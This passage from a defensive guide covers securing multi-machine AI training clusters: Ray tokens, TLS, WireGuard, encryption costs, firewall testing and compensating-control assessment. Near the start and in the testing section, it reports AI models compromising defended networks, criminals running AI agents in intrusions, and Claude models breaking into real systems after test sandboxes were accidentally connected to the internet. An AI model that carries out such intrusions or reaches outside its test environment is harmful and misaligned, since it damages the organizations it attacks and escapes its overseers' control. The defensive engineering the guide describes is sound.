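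AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alerts. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on a defended network. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that four took full control of the network and four more moved between its machines. Mythos succeeded on every attempt when given one stolen employee credential. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked only 15th, but it rivaled Mythos after Booz Allen added software that connected it to hacking tools and kept it on task. Booz Allen sells a product against such attacks, so it has an interest in alarming results, although it scored the models from network logs rather than their own reports.

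Real attackers have started to use these abilities. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes criminals who used AI workflows to target an estimated 62 organizations, with a person approving the actions.

A model faces fewer obstacles in a flat network, where every machine can connect to every other, than in these tests. The example's Ray clusters are an extreme case, because Ray itself will spread an intruder's code to every machine in a cluster. A more capable model has little advantage there, but separating the two teams limits how far any intruder can reach.

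The test results matter more for the office network. The cluster's boundary depends on the engineers' laptops and keys, and an intruder who controls a meeting-room screen has to find a way to one of those laptops. If all 2,000 office hosts can connect to each other, the company is relying on that search being slow and difficult, which it can no longer safely assume. The company should put the engineers' laptops on a separate network segment that refuses connections from the other office hosts.

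Alerts are still useful for catching an attacker who is searching the network. A training cluster contacts the same few services in every run, so a machine that suddenly tries dozens of addresses should stand out. The company can also plant decoys, such as a fake credential that no legitimate program uses, and send an alert when someone tries it. In the Marimo case, the human attacker avoided a trap that had caught every AI-driven attacker Sysdig had studied exploiting the same flaw.

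## Adding authentication and encryption inside the boundary

The operator can reduce the risk from hostile programs on the 17 admitted machines by making Ray require a credential and by adding checks around software that can't require one. Some of these checks also encrypt traffic, which has little effect on job submissions but can slow training badly if the gradients are encrypted too.

### How Ray's token works

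Since version 2.52.0, Ray has supported token authentication, with one token shared by every machine and client in a cluster. Ray rejects requests with a missing or incorrect token. By default, each machine stores the token in plain text in `~/.ray/auth_token`. Ray's developers recommend keeping the token in a file rather than an environment variable, which other code on the machine may read.

The token protects most of the Ray ports in the inventory. Ray's *Token Authentication*, a design document for Ray developers, lists the dashboard, the control store and the other services that coordinate the cluster as protected. Most of these use gRPC, a protocol that lets one process call functions in another, and Ray's shared gRPC code checks the token automatically. But a developer who adds a web service to Ray has to add the check by hand, so the operator should retest Ray's ports after every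 upgrade. Saglam notes one deliberate exception, for connections that only programs on the same machine can open.

In the example, each team has its own Ray cluster and should have its own token. The tokens help most where NetworkPolicies fail, such as between pods on the host's network. Team B's jobs could still connect to team A's Ray ports, but Ray would reject their requests. The tokens also stop a malicious web page from submitting jobs through an engineer's browser.

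Ray cannot tell apart users who share a token. Anyone who has team A's token can do anything on team A's Ray cluster, and Ray's logs cannot show which engineer used it. Jobs can usually read the token too, because their code runs on machines that store it, often under the same account as Ray. The token never expires, so when an engineer leaves the company, the operator has to restart the cluster with a new token. The dashboard's login lasts 30 days, but its browser cookie contains the token, so an intruder who steals the cookie can keep using the token after the login expires.

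Ray does not encrypt the token. An engineer's SSH tunnel protects the token on the way to the head node, but the token crosses the network between the 16 machines in plain text unless the operator adds encryption. Anyone who captures that traffic can copy the token and use it from any machine the firewall admits.

The token does not protect the training processes' own connections. Ray's source code shows that Ray Train, the part of Ray that runs training jobs, leaves the exchange of gradients to PyTorch. Even on a Ray cluster with a token, PyTorch's store on port 29500 accepts connections from anyone who can reach it.

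### The dispute over the default

Saglam's announcement of November 21, 2025 described the token as an "opt-out" feature, which would normally mean it was on unless someone disabled it. But version 2.52.0, released five days later, left the token off by default, so an operator who upgraded without changing any settings still had an open cluster.

OSV's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) dates the public record of Ray 2.52.0's insecure default, which leaves token authentication off, to November 27, one day after the release. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* credits Jonathan Leitschuh, a researcher, with reporting the flaw and rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. It also notes that Anyscale recommends enabling token authentication and plans to turn it on by default.

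The entry lists only version 2.52.0, although the next six minor versions kept the same default. As with the entry for the Jobs API, scanners that match exact version numbers can therefore give wrong results.

By December 2026, Anyscale had made only part of the promised change. Version 2.59, released on October 2, 2026, according to pepy.tech's *ray* download statistics page, turned the token on by default for local clusters, which a developer starts on a single computer. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.61 will extend the default to all clusters, but the newest release at the end of November was 2.60.1.

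Many users install older versions anyway. When 2.59.0 was the latest release, a three-month count by pepy.tech attributed more than half of all downloads to versions 2.53.0 through 2.58.0. Automated build systems account for some of those downloads, so the figure does not measure how many clusters run without a token.

Ray 2.59 and 2.60 can still start a multi-machine cluster without authentication. The command `ray start --head` turns authentication on if it finds a token. Otherwise, it logs a warning and starts the cluster without authentication. This can happen even after an engineer has created a token, if the token is under a personal account and the head node runs under a service account with a different home directory. Ray looks only in the service account's directory and doesn't find the token.

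Worker machines have the opposite problem. They ignore their token unless the operator sets `RAY_AUTH_MODE=token`, so they cannot join a head node that requires one. An engineer who needs the cluster quickly may get around this by turning authentication off everywhere. The operator can prevent both problems by putting `RAY_AUTH_MODE=token` in the configuration of all 16 machines. Ray then will not start on a machine without a token.

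From Ray 2.61, a head node without a token will not start unless someone has explicitly disabled authentication. This makes upgrades risky, because setting `RAY_AUTH_MODE=disabled` is the quickest way to get an old cluster running again. The operator should distribute the tokens before upgrading and search the configuration files for that setting afterward.

### Telling users apart with Kubernetes permissions

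Since version 2.55.0, Ray can identify individual users on Kubernetes by passing each caller's credential to Kubernetes, which checks who the caller is and whether that person may use the Ray cluster. An administrator grants access through the `ray:write` permission. To remove one engineer's access, the administrator deletes that engineer's grant, and nobody else needs a new credential. Ray's developers warn that the change can take up to five minutes to take effect because Ray caches the results of recent checks.

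This comes much closer to what a compensating control has to match, but it leaves some gaps. The guide describes only the one permission, so it offers no way to let someone view the dashboard without also letting them submit jobs. The sample configuration lets Ray's own containers write to every Ray cluster in their namespace. If two teams shared a namespace, a job from one team could use its container's credential to submit work to the other team's cluster. The example company avoids this by giving each team its own namespace.

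The method also needs a Kubernetes credential in every Ray container, including the training workers that would not otherwise need one. Malware like that in the infected LiteLLM packages looks for such credentials, so the operator should give the account behind them only the permissions in Ray's guide.

The guide shows how to log in with an access token from Google Cloud's command-line tool, but that token may also give access to other Google Cloud services. Ray sends it without encryption by default, and an intruder who controlled the head node could capture it when an engineer logs in. A Kubernetes credential made only for Ray would expose much less if stolen.

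### Adding checks around the software

An identity-checking proxy in front of the dashboard can add the Ray token to each permitted request, so engineers never handle the token. Some proxies remove or replace the usual `Authorization` header, so Ray also accepts the token in `X-Ray-Authorization`.

Upgrading Ray to version 2.61 may break a proxy in front of a cluster that has authentication turned off. Ray's dashboard will then reject any request with an `Authorization` header, even if the proxy added the header for its own purposes. The operator can configure the proxy to remove the header, but turning on token authentication solves the problem and also protects the cluster.

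Ray has a mutual TLS option that encrypts gRPC connections and requires both sides to present a certificate. Ray's *TLS Authentication* describes a Kubernetes setup in which each pod creates its own certificate when it starts. The certificate identifies the pod but not the person who started it. The dashboard and the Jobs API use HTTP instead of gRPC, so they still need the token and an SSH tunnel or another encrypted route.

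The sample setup also gives pods access to the private key of the certificate authority, which signs all the certificates. Anyone who steals that key can create a certificate that the whole cluster accepts. Ray's developers intend the sample only for demonstrations and warn against keeping this key in a Kubernetes Secret in production. A separate certificate manager can sign the certificates without giving pods the key, and Red Hat's OpenShift AI includes one in its automatic setup.

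A service mesh is a set of proxies, like the ones SAP ran with Istio, that can add mutual TLS without any change to the training software. The proxies encrypt the traffic and check each other's certificates. Istio's certificates identify a pod's Kubernetes service account, so they can identify a job if the company gives each job its own account.

Ray's many ports make a service mesh awkward to set up. Ray's *mTLS and L7 observability with Istio* explains that the operator has to list every port individually. The default range of 9,998 worker ports is too long to list and can cause memory problems in Kubernetes, so the guide's sample uses 11. PyTorch and NCCL also open random ports, which the operator can't list in advance. In Istio's strict mode, which refuses connections without mutual TLS, a training job that uses those ports may fail to start.

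People then add exceptions to get their work done. In *Access ray cluster (kuberay) interactively using `ray.init("ray://")`*, a post on Ray's forum, a user could not connect a notebook to Ray with mutual TLS in strict mode, so they turned it off for ports 8265 and 10001. The mesh still protected the other ports, but these two are the most dangerous because, without a token, they give complete access to the cluster. Adding the notebook to the mesh would have avoided the exception.

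### Encrypting traffic between machines

WireGuard and IPsec encrypt network packets between machines, whichever program sent them. They can protect Ray, PyTorch's store, NCCL's start-up connections and JAX's coordinator without changing those programs. Each machine proves its identity with a key. Because the key identifies only the machine, an intruder's program running there can use the encrypted connection as freely as a training job can.

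With WireGuard, the operator creates a key pair for each of the 16 machines and gives every machine the public keys of the other 15. Some Kubernetes network plugins, including Cilium and Calico, can do this automatically. The operator should check whether the plugin also encrypts traffic from pods that use the host's network, as GPU jobs often do.

Adding a tunnel leaves the old route between the machines open. PyTorch's store listens on every network interface, so it would still accept unencrypted connections from outside the tunnel. On AWS, the operator can fix this by changing the security group's rule for traffic between members to allow only WireGuard's port, normally UDP 51820, instead of all traffic. The group no longer has to admit tens of thousands of ports, because that traffic now travels inside the tunnel. This does not work for a cluster that uses EFA, because EFA needs the rule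 that allows all traffic.

Tunnels in the operating system also do not protect RDMA traffic, because it goes straight to the network card. Some network cards can encrypt RoCE traffic with IPsec in hardware, but the operator has to confirm that the cards, their drivers and the provider all support it.

The table compares the methods.

| Method | What it identifies | What it protects | What it misses |
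|---|---|---|---|
| Ray token | Anyone who has the cluster's secret | Ray's own services | PyTorch and NCCL; it does not encrypt anything |
| Ray with Kubernetes permissions | A user or service account | Ray's own services | PyTorch and NCCL; it does not encrypt anything |
| Identity-checking proxy | A user | Dashboard and Jobs API | Traffic that does not pass through the proxy |
| Ray's mutual TLS | A pod | Ray's gRPC connections | Dashboard, Jobs API, PyTorch and NCCL |
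| Service mesh | A service account, or a job if each has its own | TCP connections on listed ports | RDMA, random ports and most host-network pods |
| WireGuard or IPsec | A machine | Ordinary network traffic between machines | RDMA, unless the network card encrypts it; differences between programs on one machine |

### What PyTorch, Gloo, NCCL and JAX offer

PyTorch has one little-known option for encryption, which is to run Gloo, the library it uses to exchange data between CPUs, over TLS. *GlooDeviceFactory.cpp*, in the PyTorch 2.6.0 source code, shows that the operator selects this by setting `GLOO_DEVICE_TRANSPORT=TCP_TLS`. Other environment variables name a private key, a certificate and the certificate authority to trust. The option exists only in copies of PyTorch compiled with it. Selecting it in any other copy stops the job with an error, which is safer than continuing without encryption.

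Gloo's TLS adds little protection to a GPU cluster. PyTorch's documentation recommends NCCL for training on NVIDIA GPUs and Gloo for training on CPUs, so Gloo's TLS would not encrypt the gradients in the example. The processes also have to find each other before Gloo can connect them, and PyTorch's more flexible rendezvous procedure still uses TCPStore for this by default. Someone who altered a Gloo address in TCPStore could stop the job, although an impostor without a valid certificate should not be able to join it.

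NCCL still relies on the random number that its processes share through PyTorch's store. JAX's usual start-up call takes the coordinator's address and the number of processes, but no password or certificate. Operators should treat both as unauthenticated unless the installed version's documentation describes a credential.

Such an option is feasible, since other distributed software already has one. Dask, which also spreads Python programs over a cluster, supports mutual TLS between all its parts. According to Dask's *TLS/SSL*, the operator turns it on by using an address that begins with `tls://` and supplying the certificates. By default, Dask still sends data unauthenticated and unencrypted. According to NVIDIA's *TLS*, Dynamo, a system for running trained models on many machines, also supports encryption but leaves it off until the operator configures it. An operator should therefore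 check the settings of a running cluster even when the software supports TLS.

### What encrypting the gradients costs

A model with seven billion parameters produces 14 GB of gradients per step if each gradient takes two bytes. Suppose the eight GPUs in each machine first combine their gradients, and the 16 machines then exchange the results in a ring. Each machine sends 2 × 15 × 14 / 16 = 26.25 GB, or 210 gigabits, per step, by the formula for a ring all-reduce. The table shows how long that takes at different speeds.

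| Speed per machine | Time to send 26.25 GB |
|---|---|
| 400 gigabits per second | 0.5 seconds |
| 100 gigabits per second | 2.1 seconds |
| 40 gigabits per second | 5.3 seconds |
| 10 gigabits per second | 21 seconds |

The effect on training depends on how much of this time overlaps with computation. If a step needs three seconds of computation and the overlap is perfect, an exchange at 400 gigabits per second adds no time. Through a tunnel that carries 40 gigabits per second, the step takes at least 5.3 seconds, or 75% longer. At $3 per GPU-hour, a one-week run on 128 GPUs costs about $64,500, and the tunnel would add about $48,000. The tunnel would have to carry at least 70 gigabits per second to avoid any slowdown in this example.

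The figure of 40 gigabits per second is an assumption. Actual tunnel speed depends on the processors, the packet size and the number of parallel connections. The operator can measure it by running the network test program `iperf3` between two machines, once through the tunnel and once outside it. Testing during a training job is more realistic because the job competes with the tunnel for processor time. Dividing 210 by the measured speed gives the exchange time for this model.

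Most of the slowdown from WireGuard comes from encryption and from giving up RDMA, which leaves the processors to handle data that the network cards would otherwise move. The extra headers play a minor part, adding 60 bytes to each packet on an IPv4 network, or about 4% of a 1,500-byte packet.

The average slowdown of 8.68 times that Lee and colleagues measured does not predict the speed of a tunnel between machines, because their GPUs encrypted each message separately. A tunnel encrypts packets, so its overhead does not depend on the number of all-reduces in the same way. Ray's developers say its TLS slows small workloads considerably and large ones relatively less, but they give no figures. Ray's TLS would not slow the gradients in the example, because they travel through NCCL.

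Authentication at the start of a job takes very little processor time compared with encrypting the gradients. If each of the 128 processes makes ten secured connections, and each connection takes 5 milliseconds of processor time, the total is 6.4 seconds per job, spread over 16 machines. Encrypting the gradients can take almost that much time at every step.

### Dividing the traffic

For most clusters, it makes sense to authenticate and encrypt the control traffic, which includes job submissions, Ray's internal messages and the connections that start a job. The gradients can stay unencrypted on a GPU fabric that the operator has isolated with partition keys.

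In the example, the operator turns on a separate Ray token for each team and connects the machines with WireGuard over the ordinary network. The tunnel protects the tokens from eavesdroppers and carries PyTorch's start-up traffic. For jobs that run directly on the machines, these settings keep the two kinds of traffic apart, where `wg0` is the tunnel's network interface:

```text
MASTER_ADDR=<the tunnel address of the machine that hosts the store>
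GLOO_SOCKET_IFNAME=wg0
NCCL_SOCKET_IFNAME=wg0
NCCL_NET=IB
```

The last line makes NCCL use InfiniBand for the gradients, so if the connection fails, the job stops with an error that points to the InfiniBand fabric. Without this setting, NCCL may fall back to the tunnel. The job would then keep running, but much more slowly, and the operator might wrongly conclude that WireGuard slows all training.

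If the teams have separate WireGuard networks, team B's machines cannot reach team A's store through team A's tunnel, even though PyTorch itself still does not authenticate connections. This works only while each machine belongs to one team, so the operator has to change the keys when a machine moves to the other team.

Some clusters also need to encrypt the gradients. The clearest case is a job that runs across two data centers, because its gradients travel over cables that other companies own or maintain. A contract or regulation may also require encryption for all traffic, for example when a hospital trains on patient records. Encryption is also needed when a company trains a valuable model on a fabric it shares with a provider's other customers and does not trust those customers or the provider's staff.

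Such a company should look for encryption in the network cards before considering a software tunnel, and should measure a full training step with encryption on before committing to a long run. If it is worried only about the provider's other customers, a dedicated fabric removes most of that risk without slowing the job.

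## Testing the boundary and deciding whether it is enough

The example company now has firewall rules, NetworkPolicies, partition keys, outbound limits and tokens. Any of these can look correct in a configuration file and still not work. The operator can find such faults by attempting the connections that the boundary should block. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during tests because a misconfiguration had connected the test environments to the internet. The models had been told that these environments were offline simulations.

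### How to read a failed connection

A failed connection does not prove that a firewall blocked it, because there may have been no program listening on the port. On an idle cluster, for example, a connection to PyTorch's port 29500 fails even without a firewall.

The operator can avoid this mistake by opening a harmless listener for the test and first confirming that a permitted machine can reach it:

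```text
# On the cluster machine under test
ncat -lk 29500

# From a permitted machine (must connect), then a forbidden one (must time out)
ncat -zv -w 5 <address of the cluster machine> 29500
```

The `ncat` program comes with Nmap, a free port scanner that can check many ports at once. Nmap's *Port Scanning Techniques* explains how the scanner classifies each port. A port is "open" if the target accepts the connection and "closed" if the target sends a reset, which means no program is listening. A port is "filtered" if no reply arrives after several attempts, usually because a firewall dropped the packets.

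AWS security groups drop forbidden packets silently, so a scan of the example cluster from the office should show every port as filtered. A port shown as closed would be a fault, because it means the scan received a reset, and so the packet reached the machine. According to Nmap's reference guide, a program could open that port later. Some other firewalls send resets themselves, so with those only the test with a listener gives a clear answer.

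A scan can also check too few ports. According to Nmap's *Port Scanning Basics*, Nmap checks 1,000 TCP ports by default, less than 2% of the total, so it would miss most of Ray's random ports. The option `-p-` checks nearly all of them. Mistyping the address is another risk, because every port can also show as filtered when no machine uses that address.

### The connections that must fail

| Where the test starts | Tool and target | Expected result | What can cause a false pass |
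|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | Nmap, against every public address in the cloud account | No route to a Ray or PyTorch port | The address list omits a load balancer |
| Company network | Nmap on all ports of all 16 machines | Every port filtered | The tester's part of the office has stricter rules than the rest |
| Other team's pod | `ncat`, against a listener in a training pod | Timeout | The test pods have their own addresses, but real jobs use the host's network |
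| Another tenant's fabric port | `ib_write_bw`, against a machine in another partition | No data transfer | A firewall blocks the tool's set-up connection |
| Cluster, outward | `curl` and `dig`, from a training pod | No direct connection and no outside DNS query | The name lookup fails, so `curl` never tries to connect |

The internet test should run from a rented server outside the company, since a firewall may treat the office's address differently. The operator repeats the test with Nmap's `-6` option if any machine has an IPv6 address.

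The operator should test every pair of machines that spans the two teams, because the network plugin enforces policies separately on each machine and may have failed on only one. Counting each direction separately, the NetworkPolicies are supposed to block 128 connections. With a five-second timeout, testing them one after another takes about 11 minutes, or 40 seconds if all 16 machines test at once. The test should use IP addresses so that a DNS failure is not mistaken for a blocked connection.

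In addition to the three InfiniBand checks on keys and visibility, the fabric needs a test that moves data. `ib_write_bw`, from the open-source perftest tools, writes data into another machine's memory over RDMA. A copy of the program runs on each machine, and the two copies first exchange connection details over TCP, normally on port 18515. If a firewall blocks that exchange, the program fails before it uses the fabric, and the operator learns nothing about the partitions. The operator therefore opens that TCP port between the two machines during the test. Each run uses only one partition key, so the operator repeats the test for each key in the InfiniBand port's table, using the `--pkey_index` option.

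A company that rents machines cannot run this test from a stranger's account, but it can rent a second cluster under another account of its own and test from there. SemiAnalysis found faults at commercial GPU clouds, which is a good reason to run the test before relying on a provider's assurances.

The outbound tests should run in a pod with the same network settings and credentials as a real training job:

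- **Direct connection.** The pod tries to reach a web server that the company runs on the internet, using its numeric address and bypassing the proxy. The attempt should time out. The operator confirms from elsewhere that the server is running.
- **DNS.** The pod looks up a random name under a domain that the company owns. An error message is not enough for a pass, because the query may have left the network before the error came back. The operator checks that the domain's name server received nothing.
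- **Metadata service.** The pod asks for an IMDSv2 token. An ordinary request without a token fails under IMDSv2 even when the pod could have obtained one.
- **Storage.** The pod tries to write a file to a bucket in a second AWS account, using credentials that can write there from elsewhere. With weaker credentials, the attempt might fail because of missing permissions, and the endpoint policy would remain untested.

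### Ray's port checker

Ray's developers publish an open-source port-checking script that automates part of the internet test. It runs a task on each machine to list the ports Ray is using, then sends the list to a server on the internet, which tries to connect back. This gives better evidence of internet exposure than a socket listing, because a service that listens on 0.0.0.0 may still be unreachable from outside.

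A warning from the script needs immediate attention, although it may be harmless. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* explains that the server doesn't check which program answered or whether that program requires a login.

A clean result is weaker evidence. The server tests the address the script's message came from. If the message left through a NAT gateway or a proxy, the server tests that device and may report no open ports even if the cluster is exposed. On Kubernetes, the port that Ray reports may differ from the one outsiders would use. The script also ignores ports that Ray did not open, including PyTorch's.

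The example cluster has no direct route to the internet, so the hosted server is of little use. The operator can instead run the tool's server on an office machine, with a temporary outbound rule that lets the cluster contact it. This tests the path from the office and avoids sending the company's addresses and open ports to Anyscale. The hosted version better suits the small Ray clusters that researchers start on their own cloud machines with public addresses.

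### Catching changes after the first test

An engineer may add a temporary exception, or a replacement machine may join without the right security group. The operator can catch such changes by repeating the tests every night from a small office machine and from a test pod in each team's namespace. Each run should include a connection that must succeed. If that connection fails or no result arrives, the system should raise an alert, because a broken test would otherwise look like a secure boundary.

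If a job is using port 29500, the nightly test can open its listener on a free port. The example's rules between teams and from the office apply equally to all ports, so the result also holds for port 29500.

In its May 2025 draft on securing supercomputers, NIST warns that scanning these systems with general company tools can slow them and give wrong results. The listener tests send only a few packets, so the operator can run them nightly and save the full port scans for idle periods. Boundary tests need to cover every machine because otherwise identical machines can have different firewall rules, though NIST suggests that for vulnerability scans, testing one of several identical machines may be enough.

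Flow logs record which addresses exchanged traffic, on which ports, and whether the firewall accepted it. In the example, new incoming connections should come only from cluster machines or, on port 22, from the gateway. Any other accepted incoming connection should raise an alert. The alert rule has to exclude replies from the package mirror and storage services, which AWS's logs also list as accepted incoming traffic.

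A flow log records only traffic that occurred, so it can't reveal a bad rule until somebody uses that rule. AWS's flow logs also omit queries to the built-in DNS resolver and requests to the metadata service. They cannot show traffic between two pods on the same machine, and WireGuard hides the ports that programs use inside the tunnel. The operator therefore also needs the nightly tests and an alert whenever someone edits a security group, a NetworkPolicy or a partition.

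### What the payment card industry asks of a substitute

Passing every test shows that the boundary works as designed. The company still has to decide whether that design is an adequate substitute for authentication. NIST's definition requires "comparable protection," which leaves much to the assessor's judgment. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), known as PCI DSS, has more specific criteria. The standard applies to organizations that handle payment card data, so it does not bind the example company, but its criteria also suit other systems.

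A company must first have a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint that prevents it from meeting the original requirement. PyTorch's TCPStore and NCCL have no authentication to turn on, which is a technical constraint. Ray has supported token authentication since version 2.52.0, so a company that leaves it off can no longer claim that Ray lacks it. The company would need another reason, such as an essential program that works only with an older version, and a plan to replace that program.

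The compensating control must then satisfy five conditions, which apply to the cluster as follows:

- **It meets the intent and rigor of the original requirement.** Authentication limits who can run code and makes it possible to trace what they did. A firewall that admits 2,000 office hosts does neither. A gateway with personal accounts does much of both.
- **It provides a similar level of defense.** The assessor should compare the boundary with a login that works, including against an attacker who already controls one admitted machine. This is the hardest condition for network isolation to meet.
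- **It goes "above and beyond" other requirements.** A company cannot count a safeguard that the standard already demands for the same item. It may count one that the standard demands for a different purpose, or combine it with new measures. An ordinary company firewall is therefore weak evidence, while a rule that admits only the gateway is stronger.
- **It addresses the risk that the missing requirement creates.** For Ray and PyTorch, that means an intruder running code on every machine that accepts the traffic.
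- **It works now and in the future.** It cannot excuse a past failure. If the cluster was open to the office last quarter, the company still has to check its machines for signs of an intruder.

PCI DSS includes an example that closely resembles the training cluster. In it, a company cannot fix a flaw in a network service because the vendor has not released an update. The company separates the service from the rest of the network, admits only the devices that need it, and monitors all traffic to it for attacks. The example cluster has the first two measures, but monitoring all its traffic is harder. A monitoring system cannot read the traffic inside the engineers' SSH tunnels or WireGuard, and InfiniBand traffic bypasses it. The company running the cluster has to rely more on records from the gateway, from Ray and from the machines themselves.

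The example also concerns a temporary problem, whereas PyTorch's developers have not announced a plan to add the missing check. The company should therefore expect to maintain its boundary for as long as it uses the software.

An assessor must review each compensating control every year. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*, from June 2026, adds that nobody who designed a control may assess it. It also calls for documentation that makes sense without a verbal explanation. In the example, the operator who wrote the firewall rules should give the test plan to a colleague who didn't write them.

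### Whether NIST's rules for supercomputers excuse missing authentication

The final version of SP 800-234, NIST's security overlay for supercomputers (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026), keeps the moderate baseline and the total of 60 tailored controls from the May 2025 draft. The detailed wording discussed here comes from that draft, so an assessor should check each control against the final text before citing it.

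The NIST draft contains two exceptions that an operator might use to defend software without authentication. In one, NIST acknowledges that encrypting traffic inside a supercomputer may not be practical yet and suggests private, non-routable networks as a possible compensating control, for example for MPI jobs. This supports leaving gradients unencrypted on an isolated GPU fabric. But the constraint doesn't apply everywhere, since AWS's *Data protection* notes that some AWS machines automatically encrypt the traffic between them in hardware.

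The encryption exception covers only confidentiality and tampering. A private network makes it hard for an outsider to read or alter a message, but it gives the recipient no way to know which insider sent it.

The other exception concerns multi-factor authentication. Users should have to pass it to enter the system, but they may then connect between machines without it as long as they are "using the same identity." If they change identity inside the system, they should have to pass it again.

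This exception removes the second factor for a user the system has already identified, but Ray without a token never identifies the user. Ray uses its own service account to run every job, regardless of which engineer submitted it. On a strict reading, that is a change of identity, for which NIST calls for another multi-factor check.

The draft also leaves several ordinary requirements unchanged. Organizations must still identify and authenticate users (IA-2), and do the same for devices before they connect (IA-3). Under AC-14, an organization must list and justify whatever users may do without logging in. That control suits actions such as reading a public web page. An operator who relied on it for Ray would have to justify letting unidentified users run any code.

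The NIST draft's treatment of jobs provides a better argument for network isolation. Users may reach only the machines the scheduler has assigned to them, and connections between a job's authorized processes count as authorized internal connections. If one user's job has eight machines to itself and nobody else can reach them, every process there runs on that user's behalf, so the network location identifies the user almost as well as a login would. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's user-based firewall enforces a similar rule, and two of its designers, Prout and Reuther, also co-wrote the draft.

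NIST's reasoning therefore applies reasonably well to PyTorch's store and NCCL inside a single job, as long as people must log in to start one. It does not apply to an unauthenticated Ray cluster that several people can reach.

### A worked assessment for the example cluster

The company assesses its cluster on December 7, 2026. It has moved to the provider with the InfiniBand fabric, recreated its firewall rules there and turned on Ray's token authentication. The table follows the PCI DSS worksheet and adds a verdict, the remaining risk, an owner and a review date. In all three cases, the original requirement is meant to let only identified people run code, and only where they have permission.

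| | One trusted team | Two teams | Outside tenants or untrusted code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Constraint** | PyTorch's store and NCCL have no login | Same | Same |
| **Compensating controls** | Gateway with personal keys and multi-factor login; 17 admitted hosts; Ray token; WireGuard; outbound limits | The same, plus a separate Ray cluster, token, namespace, WireGuard network and fabric partition for each team | The two-team controls |
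| **Added risk** | An intruder on one machine can take over all 16 | A fault in one layer can expose the other team's data | A tenant can attack shared systems from inside the boundary |
| **Validation** | Internet, office and outbound tests | Those tests, plus all 128 directions between teams and the fabric test | The two-team tests, repeated with root access from a tenant's account |
| **Maintenance** | Nightly tests; alerts on rule changes | The same, plus a full retest when a machine changes teams | No tenant jobs until the company redesigns the cluster |
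| **Verdict** | Adequate | Adequate only if every test between the teams fails to connect | Inadequate |
| **Remaining risk** | Stolen keys; malicious packages; jobs that nobody can trace to one engineer | Container escapes; mistakes in Kubernetes or shared services | Theft of other tenants' data and models |
| **Owner** | Infrastructure lead | Infrastructure lead, with written consent from both team leads | Head of security |
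| **Review date** | June 7, 2027 | March 8, 2027 | Before the first tenant's job, and by March 8, 2027 |

When a single trusted team uses the cluster, every engineer is allowed to run, stop and read everything on it, so the missing permissions matter little. The gateway identifies each engineer, and the token stops other programs from submitting jobs through Ray. The main weakness is the record of who submitted each job. A company that needs a reliable record should use Ray's Kubernetes permissions instead of the shared token.

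The verdict for one team depends heavily on the token. Without it, the assessor should reject the claim of a constraint.

The two-team case gets more frequent reviews because it depends on more settings, any of which can fail without interrupting a job. In its draft, NIST asks for a review of open functions at least once a year and suggests quarterly reviews for the zones that change most often. The company reviews the whole cluster quarterly because moving machines between teams changes the computing zone too.

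Each team's Ray cluster now accepts work only from its own eight machines and the gateway. If the training pods use the host's network and the network plugin ignores policies for them, test connections between teams will succeed and the isolation should be judged inadequate. The operator can then put each team's machines in a separate security group and repeat the tests. AWS suggests separate Kubernetes clusters when projects or groups need further isolation. This would also remove the risk of sharing one Kubernetes system.

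Outside tenants change the assessment because they are allowed to run code inside the boundary. A tenant may also have root access to a machine that is supposed to enforce some of the rules. Controls that were adequate between two cooperative teams no longer provide similar protection. According to NIST's draft, a supercomputer with several tenants may also need its own tailored controls.

The company could give each outside tenant its own machines, virtual network and Kubernetes cluster, plus a dedicated fabric if the tenant needs one. It could then assess each tenant's cluster as it would a single team's. The services that tenants still share, such as storage, monitoring and fabric management tools, would need their own logins.

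The same conclusion applies when the company's own engineers run unreviewed code, such as a program from an unfamiliar repository or one that an AI agent wrote. They should run it on a separate machine with no confidential data, no reusable credentials and no route to the training cluster.
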